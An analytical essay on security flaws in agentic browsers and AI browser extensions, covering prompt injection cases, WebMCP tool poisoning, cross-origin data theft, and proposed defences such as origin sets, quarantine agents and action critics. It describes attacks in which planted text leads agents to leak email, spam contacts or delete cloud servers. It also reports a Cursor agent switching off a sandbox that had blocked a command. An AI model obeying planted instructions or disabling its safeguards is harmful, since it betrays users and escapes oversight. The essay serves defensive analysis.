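Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) mentions its built-in defences against prompt injection. Such defences do not verify who started a task. Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome* reports that Google plans to ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants. A ban would give Google grounds to remove these extensions, but Anthropic would still need to fix its own checks.

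The same trust can extend beyond the browser. On 4 November, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control claude.ai could use a feature called Dispatch to run code through Claude Desktop, even on another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other features also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. His firm sells security products and so benefits when companies take this risk seriously, but his example shows that a browser maker cannot assume damage from a hijacked panel will stay in the browser.

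### Tools supplied by websites

An agent's application can also connect to tools that its maker did not write. WebMCP, a draft proposal at W3C, would let any web page offer such tools. The page registers each tool with the browser by giving its name, a description and the inputs it expects. The agent reads the list of tools and calls one, and the page's code runs and returns a result. For example, W3C's human-resources system could offer a tool for adding holidays, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right boxes on a form.

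*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the WebMCP proposal in a real browser. The attacker was a compromised advertising or analytics script. Websites often run such scripts under their own origin, so the same-origin policy does not separate them from the site's main program. Because WebMCP's tool list does not record which script registered each tool, the attacker could replace or remove the site's tools. Tools could also remain after the user moved to another view of the site, or be labelled read-only while sending data elsewhere.

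WebMCP-Phalanx adds two layers of defence. In the browser layer, a script receives an unforgeable credential for each tool it registers and must present it to change or remove that tool. The browser also clears old tools, monitors what tools do and labels them green, yellow or red. In the agent layer, a quarantine agent inspects tool descriptions and results but cannot call tools. The privileged agent that calls them receives suspicious content only after this inspection.

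The credentials reduced successful attempts to overwrite or remove tools from 20 out of 20 to none. These attempts exploited an ordinary access-control flaw that browser code could stop. Planted instructions were harder to handle because a malicious script also receives a valid credential for its own tools. Lee and colleagues tried increasingly strong defences against such instructions in tool descriptions and tool results.

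| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Browser labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Fixed rules that remove text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantine agent that reads the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels alone did almost nothing to stop the attacks. Removing tool descriptions helped, but the agent could still choose a malicious tool by its name. With descriptions removed, 70% of attacks succeeded when the name suggested an essential step, and none succeeded when the name was unrelated to the task. The quarantine agent stopped the description attacks with either kind of name.

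The two successful attacks through returned content had the same cause. One malicious tool returned instructions telling the agent to call another tool, which would send data to the attacker. The quarantine agent could recognise those instructions, but in these two runs the privileged agent called the sending tool before they came back for inspection, because the tool's name seemed to fit the task. The sending tool's description and the status message it returned were both harmless, so no suspicious text appeared before or after the call.

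Lee and colleagues propose making the agent wait until the system has checked all the tool information it can see. Waiting would help only if the check could spot a misleading name, since the sending tool's description was already clean. In a further test, the attacker knew the quarantine agent's instructions and could see which attempts succeeded. This attacker bypassed the description check in 15 of 16 cases. The median attack needed one rewrite and worked by moving the persuasive wording into the tool's name. The zero in the table is therefore evidence of protection against known, fixed attacks, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

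The tests also show that text can still influence an agent after its source is removed. A tool on one page returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were still in the conversation. When the system also stopped treating those instructions as trusted, the rate fell to zero. Instructions saved in an agent's long-term memory raise a similar problem in the data layer.

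The full defence did not clearly make the agent worse at completing tasks. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under the description attacks, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, Lee and colleagues imitated the browser layer in JavaScript instead of building it into a browser. They also excluded extensions from their threat model, and the design would not solve the BragJack problem.

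### Displaying the result

Applications often turn a model's text reply into a formatted page. If the application inserts HTML from the reply without sanitising it (removing anything that could run or load unexpectedly), the browser may execute a script in it with the same access as the panel that displays the reply. This could be serious in an extension. For example, Claude for Chrome's side panel could start without permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Outsiders could not set that address directly, but The Hacker News warns that a script flaw in the extension's options page might let them do so.

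Replies can leak data without running a script. Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, can include an image by its web address. In the holiday task, a planted instruction could make the model write the user's personnel number into the address of an image on an attacker's server. If the panel loads images automatically, it sends the number to that server as part of the request. The user does not have to click anything, and the image can be too small to notice. An ordinary link could leak the same data, but only if someone clicks it.

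This attack combines both kinds of flaw. The model writes the address because it misinterprets the planted text, and the application sends the data because it loads images from any server. Programmers can fix the second flaw even if the model remains easy to mislead. They can strip active HTML, block remote images or load them only from approved servers, and show a link's full destination before the user opens it.

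Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes related failures in coding assistants that contain a small browser. In one attack, the assistant's reply included a link to a file in a malicious project. Once opened in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop, the file could read other files on the computer. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted the opened page to its project folder, but did not apply the restriction to a background script that the page could start. Codex had no such restriction. As of 29 October, Codex and VS Code had no fix.

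GitHub Copilot's browser let a page report its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address, so an attacker's page could appear under GitHub's login address. An extension can also imitate the assistant itself. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes a fake panel that gives users malicious commands or sends them to phishing sites. Sanitising the real assistant's replies cannot prevent this, because the user is reading replies from the fake panel.

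### Approval prompts

An application can ask the user before the agent takes a sensitive action, which can help even when the application has mistaken an attacker's command for the user's. In the Claude for Chrome case, Manifold rated the severity of the forged click 7.7 out of 10 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off. These ratings do not measure how often someone would approve the task.

Users may get tired of answering prompts. Weizman makes this objection to Workspace Trust, which asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Anthropic and Microsoft cited that prompt when they declined his reports about the file-reading attacks. He told Help Net Security that refusing makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'." That is his impression and he didn't measure it, but the design does encourage agreement, because a user who has to agree before doing any work has little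 reason to treat the prompt as a warning.

Even a careful user may not have enough information. Malwarebytes warns that a task started by a rogue extension can look like a normal Claude interaction. A permission prompt for reading Gmail does not help much if it doesn't show that another extension made the request. Forever's researchers hid a command behind a harmless-looking button on a page. Cursor's agent read the command and asked permission to run it, which the user could grant with one keypress. When a sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again.

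When Claude's side panel started without permission checks, it showed a red warning only after the session had begun. Anthropic considered this acceptable because the extension used that setting only for tasks the user had asked it to run unattended. This is reasonable as long as nobody else can change the setting.

Lee and colleagues propose asking for consent only when a tool has a red label, to avoid constant interruptions, but they did not test this interface. A same-origin attacker can also obtain a valid credential, so the browser may not label the attacker's tool red until it has detected harmful behaviour, and by then the data may already have been stolen. Asking less often could keep people attentive, but it relies on the software to recognise which cases need consent.

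Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes implementation bugs from the authority an agent has while it works, which a patch does not reduce. Approval prompts are most useful for limiting that authority. For the holiday task, the browser could ask for approval once, just before saving, and show the dates, calendar and account. The prompt would have to be inaccessible to both the agent and other extensions.

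## What the browser tools expose

An approval prompt stops a harmful step only if the user reads it and refuses. If the user approves, or the application never asks, the browser tools carry out the agent's plan through clicks, web requests and, in some products, file reads.

### From text to action

To save the dates in W3C's calendar, the model writes a tool call, which names a function such as "click" and the button to use it on. The browser maker has its last chance to catch a mistake after the model writes the call and before the browser clicks the button.

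Products give their agents very different tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser, just as the user would. Atlas has no access to local files, according to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*. According to Bargury's *PleaseFix* (2026), Comet exposes the file system and Claude can run scripts on any website. The same prompt injection could therefore do far more damage in one product than in another.

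The same-origin policy does not control these tools. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the browser labels each page's scripts and data with the page's origin and lets a script read data only if the labels match. The holiday agent reads one page and types into the other using the user's own session, so no script makes a request for the browser to check.

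Wang and colleagues treat copying by hand as authorised because the user knows about the transfer. An agent can make the same transfer without the user noticing.

Data can leak between sites even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a page from one site in a frame on another site's page. They then asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything and put the summary in a text box on the outer page. Data from the embedded page ended up in the outer page every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained planted instructions.

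### Four classes of violation

In January 2026, Trail of Bits sorted unwanted transfers between its four trust zones (chat context, third-party servers, browsing origins and the external network) into four classes. The holiday examples below are inferences from its definitions.

| Class | What crosses the boundary | Example in the holiday task |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads the planted line on the Catalan page |
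| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a browsing origin enters the chat context | The agent reads the user's personnel record |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the chat context changes something in a browsing origin | The agent logs in or edits the calendar |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the chat context leaves in an external request | The agent opens a web address containing the personnel number |

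Even without an attack, the agent has to read an outside page and edit the calendar to complete the holiday task, so a browser that blocked all such transfers could not be used for it. The more serious attacks combine several of these transfers.

INJECTION alone can produce false answers. Trail of Bits put instructions in a PDF and in a gist, a text snippet shared on GitHub. The agent then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended a fictitious company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. The Gagarin text was written as a security policy that required the agent to trust "company context" over outside sources. It also included an instruction to describe the document as being about butterflies, so a user who asked for a summary would see nothing suspicious.

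With REV_CTX_IN added, an attacker can change the user's accounts or browser records. One malicious page contained a magic link that logs anyone who opens it into the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link. The user could then enter private information in the attacker's account, believing the account was their own. In some browsers, the same combination could fill the user's history with illegal websites.

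INJECTION and CTX_OUT together leak the conversation. Trail of Bits told the agent to put the user's name in a web address and open it. Limiting the agent to approved domains didn't reliably prevent this. The researchers used a nonexistent Wikipedia address that began with the stolen data, and the data leaked when the browser looked up the address over an unencrypted connection. They also put data into Google searches alongside rare words whose use they could monitor.

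Adding CTX_IN gives the attacker data from the user's other accounts. A planted document told the agent to open a service where the user was logged in, find a name on the page and send it out in a web address. In a variation, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and leaked the city that appeared most often in the results.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with cross-site request forgery and cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's page. The attacks do similar damage, but the comparison is weaker for defenses. A website can prevent much XSS by marking special characters so that the browser displays them as text, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to make a model treat a sentence only as data.

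The analysis shows that these attacks work on real browsers. It gives no success rates, and it doesn't name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so it doesn't help a user choose a browser.

### What seven browsers allow

Roesner and Kohlbrenner did name the products, which they tested in late January and early February 2026. They built web pages on two domains and gave each page its own facts about someone called Alice. For example, an outer page said she liked cats and a frame inside it said she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. The researchers counted a behaviour if they saw it once, and they retried failed attempts at least three times in new chats.

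| Browser | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types on a page when the user asks | Types when the page gives the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
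| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

This kind of theft requires the agent to read data from another origin and put it where the attacker can collect it. Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet could do both. Copilot could read other tabs freely but could not type on a page. Firefox was the most restrictive, because its agent received only the outer page's text after the user clicked a "Summarize page" button.

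The only successful theft was against Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a form and a frame from another origin. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas followed planted instructions to include the frame's content in the summary and enter it in the form, which automatically sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame stealing data from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying in practice because sites with private data often block other sites from framing them, while many sites display advertisements in frames.

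The planted text was a simplified prompt injection, and OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had not demonstrated a complete injection. For the other three products, the study shows only that theft would be possible if an injection succeeded. Their agents refused to follow the test page's instructions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try sophisticated wording. The researchers also got Claude for Chrome to alter a page from another origin by running JavaScript, though only after the user confirmed the action.

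The results may also become outdated quickly, since Gemini gained the ability to type on pages during the study. Microsoft, whose Edge browser came out as one of the safer ones, partly funded the research through gifts, according to the University of Washington. The test pages are public, so others can check the results. The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now, whereas the Roesner and Kohlbrenner FAQ from April only urges caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

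Wang and colleagues measured how often such thefts succeed when an attacker writes more persuasive instructions. In their test, the agent first handled private information on one imitation website, such as a human-resources portal. The user then requested a harmless task on a second site, where the attacker had planted instructions to disclose that information. The researchers counted a leak only when the data exactly matched what the attacker wanted. The published results add up to 99 leaks in 150 attempts for Atlas. Comet leaked 92 times in 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

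These figures support Roesner and Kohlbrenner's warning that an agent's refusal of a crude instruction is weak evidence of safety. But they probably overstate the danger from an ordinary malicious page, because each planted instruction was a request for information the agent had just handled. A real attacker would often have to guess what the user had been doing. The researchers also ran each combination of sites only three times on Atlas and Comet, because they had to operate those browsers by hand.

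### Attacks on five vendors' agents

In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented a set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* covers agents from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. Several of the demonstrations start with planted text and end in serious damage, which the University of Washington study didn't attempt to show.

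One attack on Atlas began when a user asked it to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that a planted comment redirected Atlas to a malicious page, and the agent then opened WhatsApp Web and messaged the user's contacts, asking them to sign up too. The planted task therefore resembled the user's own request. Zenity calls this technique "intent collision". Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reports that the researchers also told Atlas it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users.

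In another attack, Atlas filled the user's Amazon cart and entered the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Rufus did so, even though the attacker had not planted any instructions for it.

The attack on Claude in Chrome needed one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. SecurityWeek explains that Claude was meant to refuse openly malicious scripts, so Zenity's researchers put theirs in a software package that Claude loaded with a harmless-looking command. The script copied the user's Gmail and shared the user's Google Drive with the attacker. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having the agent read emailed verification codes. Zenity says the attack worked even in "ask before acting" mode.

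Other attacks reached localhost, the address a computer uses for services running on itself, where many developers keep powerful tools. Comet gave the attacker control of the computer through local AI software, and Gemini did so through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code. Edge corrupted a database through the database's administration page. Gemini and Edge were supposed to block localhost, but Zenity says it quickly got around the restrictions. Zenity also planted false entries in the browser history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. As a result, Gemini deleted live servers from an Amazon Web Services account.

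Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors issued fixes while others considered the behaviour intended. The table gives their positions as reported in August.

| Product | Response and reported status |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative"; the attack remained unpatched |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI acknowledged the report and said it had strengthened protections; the attack remained unpatched, and OpenAI planned to discontinue Atlas on 9 August |
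| Comet | Perplexity blocked access to local files; researchers bypassed the block twice and reported the bypasses |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google received the findings; no specific fix reported |
| Copilot in Edge | Microsoft received the findings; no specific fix reported |

The end of Atlas does not remove the risk, because OpenAI was moving its agent to a Chrome extension and its desktop app. OpenAI told Gulf News that Atlas's newer protections also covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's safety comparison from February was a poor guide by August. Edge's agent could not act on pages when they tested it, but Zenity had since shown it changing a database.

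Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and its summary gives no success rates. Its co-founder, Michael Bargury, told Calcalist that "this is not a bug we can patch away." That is right about planted instructions in general, but browser makers can prevent some of the damage. Perplexity's block on local files failed against addresses that began with "view-source:" or ended in ".pdf", so it seems to have relied on recognising forbidden addresses. Atlas, which Zenity considers the most hardened agentic browser it tested, gave the agent no file access.

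### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

Trail of Bits suggests some measures that browser makers could adopt quickly. They could run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, which would block both CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the user would have to log in again whenever the agent needed an account. Narrower tools, such as one that works only with Gmail, would also limit the damage, but a browser might need dozens of them. Browser makers could also show users the exact text the model receives, which works better for short passages than for long documents that few people will read.

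For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes applying the same-origin policy to the agent itself:

1. The browser keeps a list of origins for each chat. Every page a tool loads and every attachment adds its origin, and each file counts as a separate one.
2. If the list is empty, the agent can make any request.
3. If the list contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin.
4. If the list contains several, the agent can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

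In the holiday task, the list is empty until the agent opens the Catalan page. After that, the agent can contact only that site, so a planted instruction cannot make it open the user's personnel record. But the agent also cannot open W3C's calendar, so the task stops halfway. Starting with the calendar doesn't help because the agent then cannot open the Catalan page.

The user could copy the dates into a new chat and ask the agent to enter them. Pasted text is neither a loaded page nor an attachment, so W3C's site would be the only origin on the list. Even if the user accidentally copied the planted line, the agent could not send the personnel record to another site. This is a reasonable precaution for a bank account, but here the user has to copy the dates, which the agent was meant to do.

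Web search is even more restricted. Trail of Bits would count a search as several origins and allow it only when the list is empty. After searching for Barcelona's holidays, the agent would not be able to open any of the results.

The rule is also weak on websites where other people can add content. Trail of Bits stole contact names and message snippets from an Instagram account by sending it a malicious message. It notes that an agent able to use the page could return the data through Instagram's own chat, so only one origin would be involved. Similarly, an instruction hidden in a colleague's calendar entry could make the holiday agent delete other entries.

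Wang and colleagues offer a less restrictive version called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and text the model writes from that material inherits the labels. If the agent tries to write the text to a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user first. In their tests in BrowserOS, it reduced violations to zero and increased running time by about 2% to 6%. However, a transfer the user approves counts as authorised, so this result does not measure how often people would approve a harmful one.

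### Origin sets and action checks in Chrome

Chrome's design allows an agent to work on several sites without asking the user about each transfer. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, accepts that the model planning the agent's actions is vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Chrome therefore surrounds it with checks that do not read those pages:

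1. When the planning model proposes a website, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task.
2. Chrome adds relevant sites to one of two sets. The agent can only read sites in the read-only set, but can also click and type on those in the read-writable set.
3. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including advertisements in frames, unless the user has shared it with the agent.
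4. Before each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives information about the proposed action but not the unfiltered page.
5. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

Chrome also checks web addresses written by the model and allows only known, public ones. This should stop the agent from putting a user's name into an invented address, as in Trail of Bits' attack. The user must confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites or signs in through Google Password Manager. The agent is also supposed to ask before making a purchase or sending a message.

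In the holiday task, Chrome could put the Catalan site in the read-only set and W3C's system in the read-writable set. The agent could then finish the job. If the planted line led the agent to try sending the personnel record to an unrelated site, the gating function should block the attempt. The agent also could not put the record in a feedback form on the Catalan site, because it would have no permission to type there.

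Chrome's first version lacked this last protection. Parker says it tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could presumably type on any site it was allowed to read. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how people used it.

The critic's isolation also limits what it can detect. If the planted line changes one of the holiday dates, the calendar entry still looks like what the user requested, and the critic cannot compare the date with the page. It might catch an attempt to delete a colleague's entry, since that has little to do with adding holidays. Checking every action with another model also takes computing power, and a mistaken rejection could interrupt a legitimate task.

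Roesner and Kohlbrenner ask how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and whether malicious input could affect the decision. Zenity's later attacks on Gemini show that Chrome's defences did not prevent serious damage, but Zenity does not identify which of these checks failed.

The table compares the three proposals, assuming that each works as its designers intend.

| Event in the holiday task | Trail of Bits' extended rule | Chrome's full design | SOPGuard |
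|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the correct dates | Blocked unless the user carries them to a new chat | Allowed | Allowed after the user confirms |
| It sends the personnel record to an unrelated site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless the user confirms |
| It enters false dates from the Catalan page | Blocked unless the user carries them over | Probably allowed | Allowed if the user confirms |
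| A colleague's calendar entry makes it delete another entry | Allowed | Permitted by the origin sets, but the critic may reject it | Allowed, as no data moves between origins |

### Misleading an agent within its limits

By giving false dates, a site can mislead an agent without making it leave the "outer envelope" of permitted actions. W3C participants had debated this problem on 12 November 2025, a month before Parker described Chrome's design. According to the minutes, the participant who had raised the example of the overpriced product did not think a supervising agent would necessarily help, because any limits broad enough for the task would also allow some results the user did not want.

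The supporter of fixed limits compared them to the boundaries between processes in an operating system, which contain a faulty program without correcting it. For the actions the limits still allow, he hoped websites and agents could communicate through more direct connections.

Zenity's attacks support his case for the outer envelope. An agent doesn't need WhatsApp to sign up for a newsletter, or Slack to summarise an inbox. A browser that limited the agent to what each task required would have blocked much of the damage, even after the model had accepted the planted instructions. The Amazon purchase supports the objection, at least for a user who had asked the agent to shop there, because both Amazon and Rufus would be inside the envelope.

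The participants disagreed about whether websites could help set the limits. One argued that sites should mark sensitive content, since attackers would find it anyway and defenders need to protect all of it. Another replied that the browser cannot tell an honest marking from a malicious one. For example, a dishonest shop could mark the real price as unsafe and give agents a higher one. Someone else pointed out that an accessibility agent might have to ignore such markings to do what its user needs.

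Some participants also objected to hiding content from the agent, as Chrome later chose to do. One warned that users would become frustrated if the agent could not help with something they could see. Another said that attacks would be impossible to diagnose if the agent and the user saw different pages. Even advertisements are hard to exclude, because someone planning a trip might want the agent to notice a discounted flight but ignore a fake virus warning.

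In the W3C minutes, one participant suggested asking the user at the start of a task which accounts the agent may read and change, and keeping the agent logged out of everything else. For the holiday task, the user could allow changes only to W3C's calendar. This would require fewer decisions than confirming every action, so it could reduce confirmation fatigue, which another participant called the biggest problem with relying on users. It would not catch a wrong date, so the user would still need to check the finished calendar against the Catalan government's list.

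## What the model exposes

A false date reaches W3C's calendar because the model accepted it from the Catalan page. The model reads whatever strangers put on the web, so they can influence its output. Browser makers also have good reasons to treat the model as a trusted part of the product, since they choose it, test it and write its instructions. It therefore doesn't belong entirely on either side of a trust boundary.

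### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. When the holiday agent plans its next step, that sequence contains the browser maker's instructions, the user's request and the text of the Catalan page. In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) call the trusted instructions the control plane and the web content the data plane, and argue that the two merge inside the model's context.

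Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A program that looks someone up in a database can send the name in a separate field, and the database will not run it as a command, whatever it contains. A model has no separate field for data. The application can put markers around the page text, and training can teach the model to give that text less authority, but the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can write similar ones. Only training can then prevent the model from following the attacker's instructions.

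The trust a model deserves also changes during a task. At the start of the holiday task, the model has read only text from the browser maker and the user. After it opens the Catalan page, whoever edited that page may partly determine its next output, even though the model is the same. Lan and Kaul therefore call the model "semi-trusted". They assume that its provider is honest but that text in the prompt can sway the model.

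Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that when an agent can see several websites, the same-origin policy becomes only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, both OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said that prompt injection may never go away entirely. OpenAI compares it to scams, which people can reduce but not abolish.

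### Four kinds of exposure

Injected instructions, such as the planted line on the Catalan page, are the most familiar problem. The attacker only has to alter a web page, not break into anything, according to Security Boulevard's (2026) account of BrowseSafe, Perplexity's research on the subject.

A page can also deceive an agent without instructions that conflict with the task. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a pop-up that welcomes the visitor back and offers saved searches and member prices. Its "Continue" button links to a malicious program. Some agents in the benchmark receive only a screenshot, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and links with their labels. Neither kind receives the link's address, so even a careful model might click. The browser's code has access to the address and could block it.

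The benchmark classes this pop-up as a form of prompt injection, whereas *Harness Matters* (2026) separates prompt injection from deceptive web design, which manipulates a page's layout or sequence of steps. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that searches for commands to an AI would not flag "Continue".

In system prompt leakage, the worked example in Onofri's talk, the model reveals its own instructions. The holiday agent's user may lose nothing directly, but an attacker can learn from the prompt which tools the agent has and how its maker has told it to recognise attacks. In the WebMCP tests, an attacker who knew the checking agent's instructions got past its check on tool descriptions in 15 of 16 cases. An output filter could block exact copies of the prompt, but a model can also paraphrase or translate it. Browser makers are safer keeping passwords and access keys out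 of the prompt and assuming that attackers will read it.

Finally, an attacker can make the model misread its input by changing text or images in ways a person would not notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) studies agents that choose which marked element in a screenshot to act on. The attacker alters an image so that the agent chooses the wrong element. The paper tests this on six models and 2,250 tasks, and argues that low success rates for earlier attacks do not establish that the agents are robust. In the holiday task, such an image might make the agent press "Delete" instead of "Save". A text filter would find no injected instruction, but the browser's code could still check the button's real label before clicking.

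Someone could also steal the model or poison its training data, but those attacks begin in the infrastructure and data layers.

### The Comet audit

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the AI features of its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which Trail of Bits published in February 2026, describes work from April 2025. The auditors first divided the system into two trust zones, compared with four in their later analysis. The two zones were the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. Tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between them. The auditors then looked for ways to make the model misuse those tools.

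They found four techniques:

- Summarisation instructions exploit the user's own request. If the user asks for a summary, the agent tends to follow directions on the page about how to summarise it.
- Fake security mechanisms present the attacker's steps as a check that the agent has to pass, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs.
- Fake system instructions imitate the format of a message from the software's developer.
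- Fake user requests imitate a message from the user, for example one saying that the earlier request was a mistake.

The auditors built five working exploits from these techniques, often combining two. In each one, when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the assistant took the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker's server. In several exploits, a harmless-looking address on the attacker's site redirected to Gmail, so the agent collected the email as if it were part of the page.

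The two forgeries support Lan and Kaul's account of the context. The attacker had no access to the system prompt or the user's chat box, and only wrote text that appeared to come from them. One exploit also depended on the auditors' accidental spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fake and ignored it. A developer who had tested only the corrected version would have concluded that the defence worked.

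Trail of Bits recommends that companies map trust boundaries and data flows before release, separate system instructions from outside content, test regularly with a library of injection techniques, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and validate and monitor its input as they would any other untrusted input. Most of these measures make a successful injection less likely, while limiting permissions reduces the damage if one succeeds.

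The audit shows that the attacks worked on a pre-launch version of Comet, but it gives no success rates. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps before release, but Brave demonstrated a similar attack on Comet in 2025. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* explains that a hidden Reddit comment contained instructions for the agent to find the user's email address, trigger a one-time login code and open Gmail. The user had again asked only for a summary.

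### Social engineering

Fake CAPTCHAs resemble social engineering, in which an attacker exploits a victim's trust instead of a technical flaw. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, published in May 2026, argues that earlier threat models concentrated on indirect prompt injection and neglected such tricks, which websites have long used on people.

The paper extends See→Act, an older model of a web agent, to cover all the components of a browser. It treats the agent as a confused deputy that cannot distinguish the steps of its task from a conventional web attack. From this it derives 20 kinds of attack, some from the web and others specific to language models. The researchers implemented 18 and found that 10 familiar web threats can re-emerge, often in a stronger form. They then reproduced 14 of the attacks across four major models from several vendors. They group the causes into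 five major failure modes.

These counts show that the problem isn't confined to one product or model. They measure how many kinds of attack can work, but give little indication of how often a particular attack would succeed against someone's browser. The claim that earlier work looked only at prompt injection is also too strong. A study of pop-up attacks was published in 2025, and in January 2026 *When Bots Take the Bait* examined social engineering of web agents through forms, pop-ups and confirmation prompts. The criticism is fairer when applied to the threat models themselves. Onofri's slide, for instance, includes "Prompt Injection" but has no box for phishing.

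In the holiday task, a site with almost the same address as W3C's could show a copy of the login page. A person might notice the odd spelling or wonder why the site wants the password again. The agent may simply log in, because its task requires it and the page offers a login form. The page contains no instruction to depart from the user's request, so training the agent to ignore embedded commands would help little. A password manager that fills in credentials only on the correct origin would help much more. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that these are, to some extent, the attacks one would use on a human, "but tailored for machines."

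An attacker can also deceive the user through the model. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that today's approval prompts describe the pending action in text written by the model or copied from labels on the page, both of which an attacker can influence. If a page misleads the agent about what a "Continue" button does, the agent may ask for permission to open the calendar when the button actually does something else. The paper proposes that the browser determine the real action from the page's structure, show it to the user, and check it again just before carrying it out.

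### Injection rates in browsers

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include how often prompt injection attacks succeed in browser use. According to the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the largest agentic-safety gains were in resistance to injection, including in browsers. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.70% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser test with the model's thinking enabled and no extra safeguards. With "auto mode" on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This mode scans the content Claude reads for injections and uses a separate classifier to review risky actions.

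The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly treats zero successful attacks as a big deal, but 129 scenarios leave some room for doubt. If the scenarios were independent and representative, the result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The Space Lab doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario. The 3.70% is presumably a share of individual attempts, since four of 129 scenarios would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%.

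Anthropic was clearer about the number of attempts allowed in an earlier test of its browser extension. An adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attacks to the target, had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These are shares of all attacks, so the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts in an environment succeeds would be higher.

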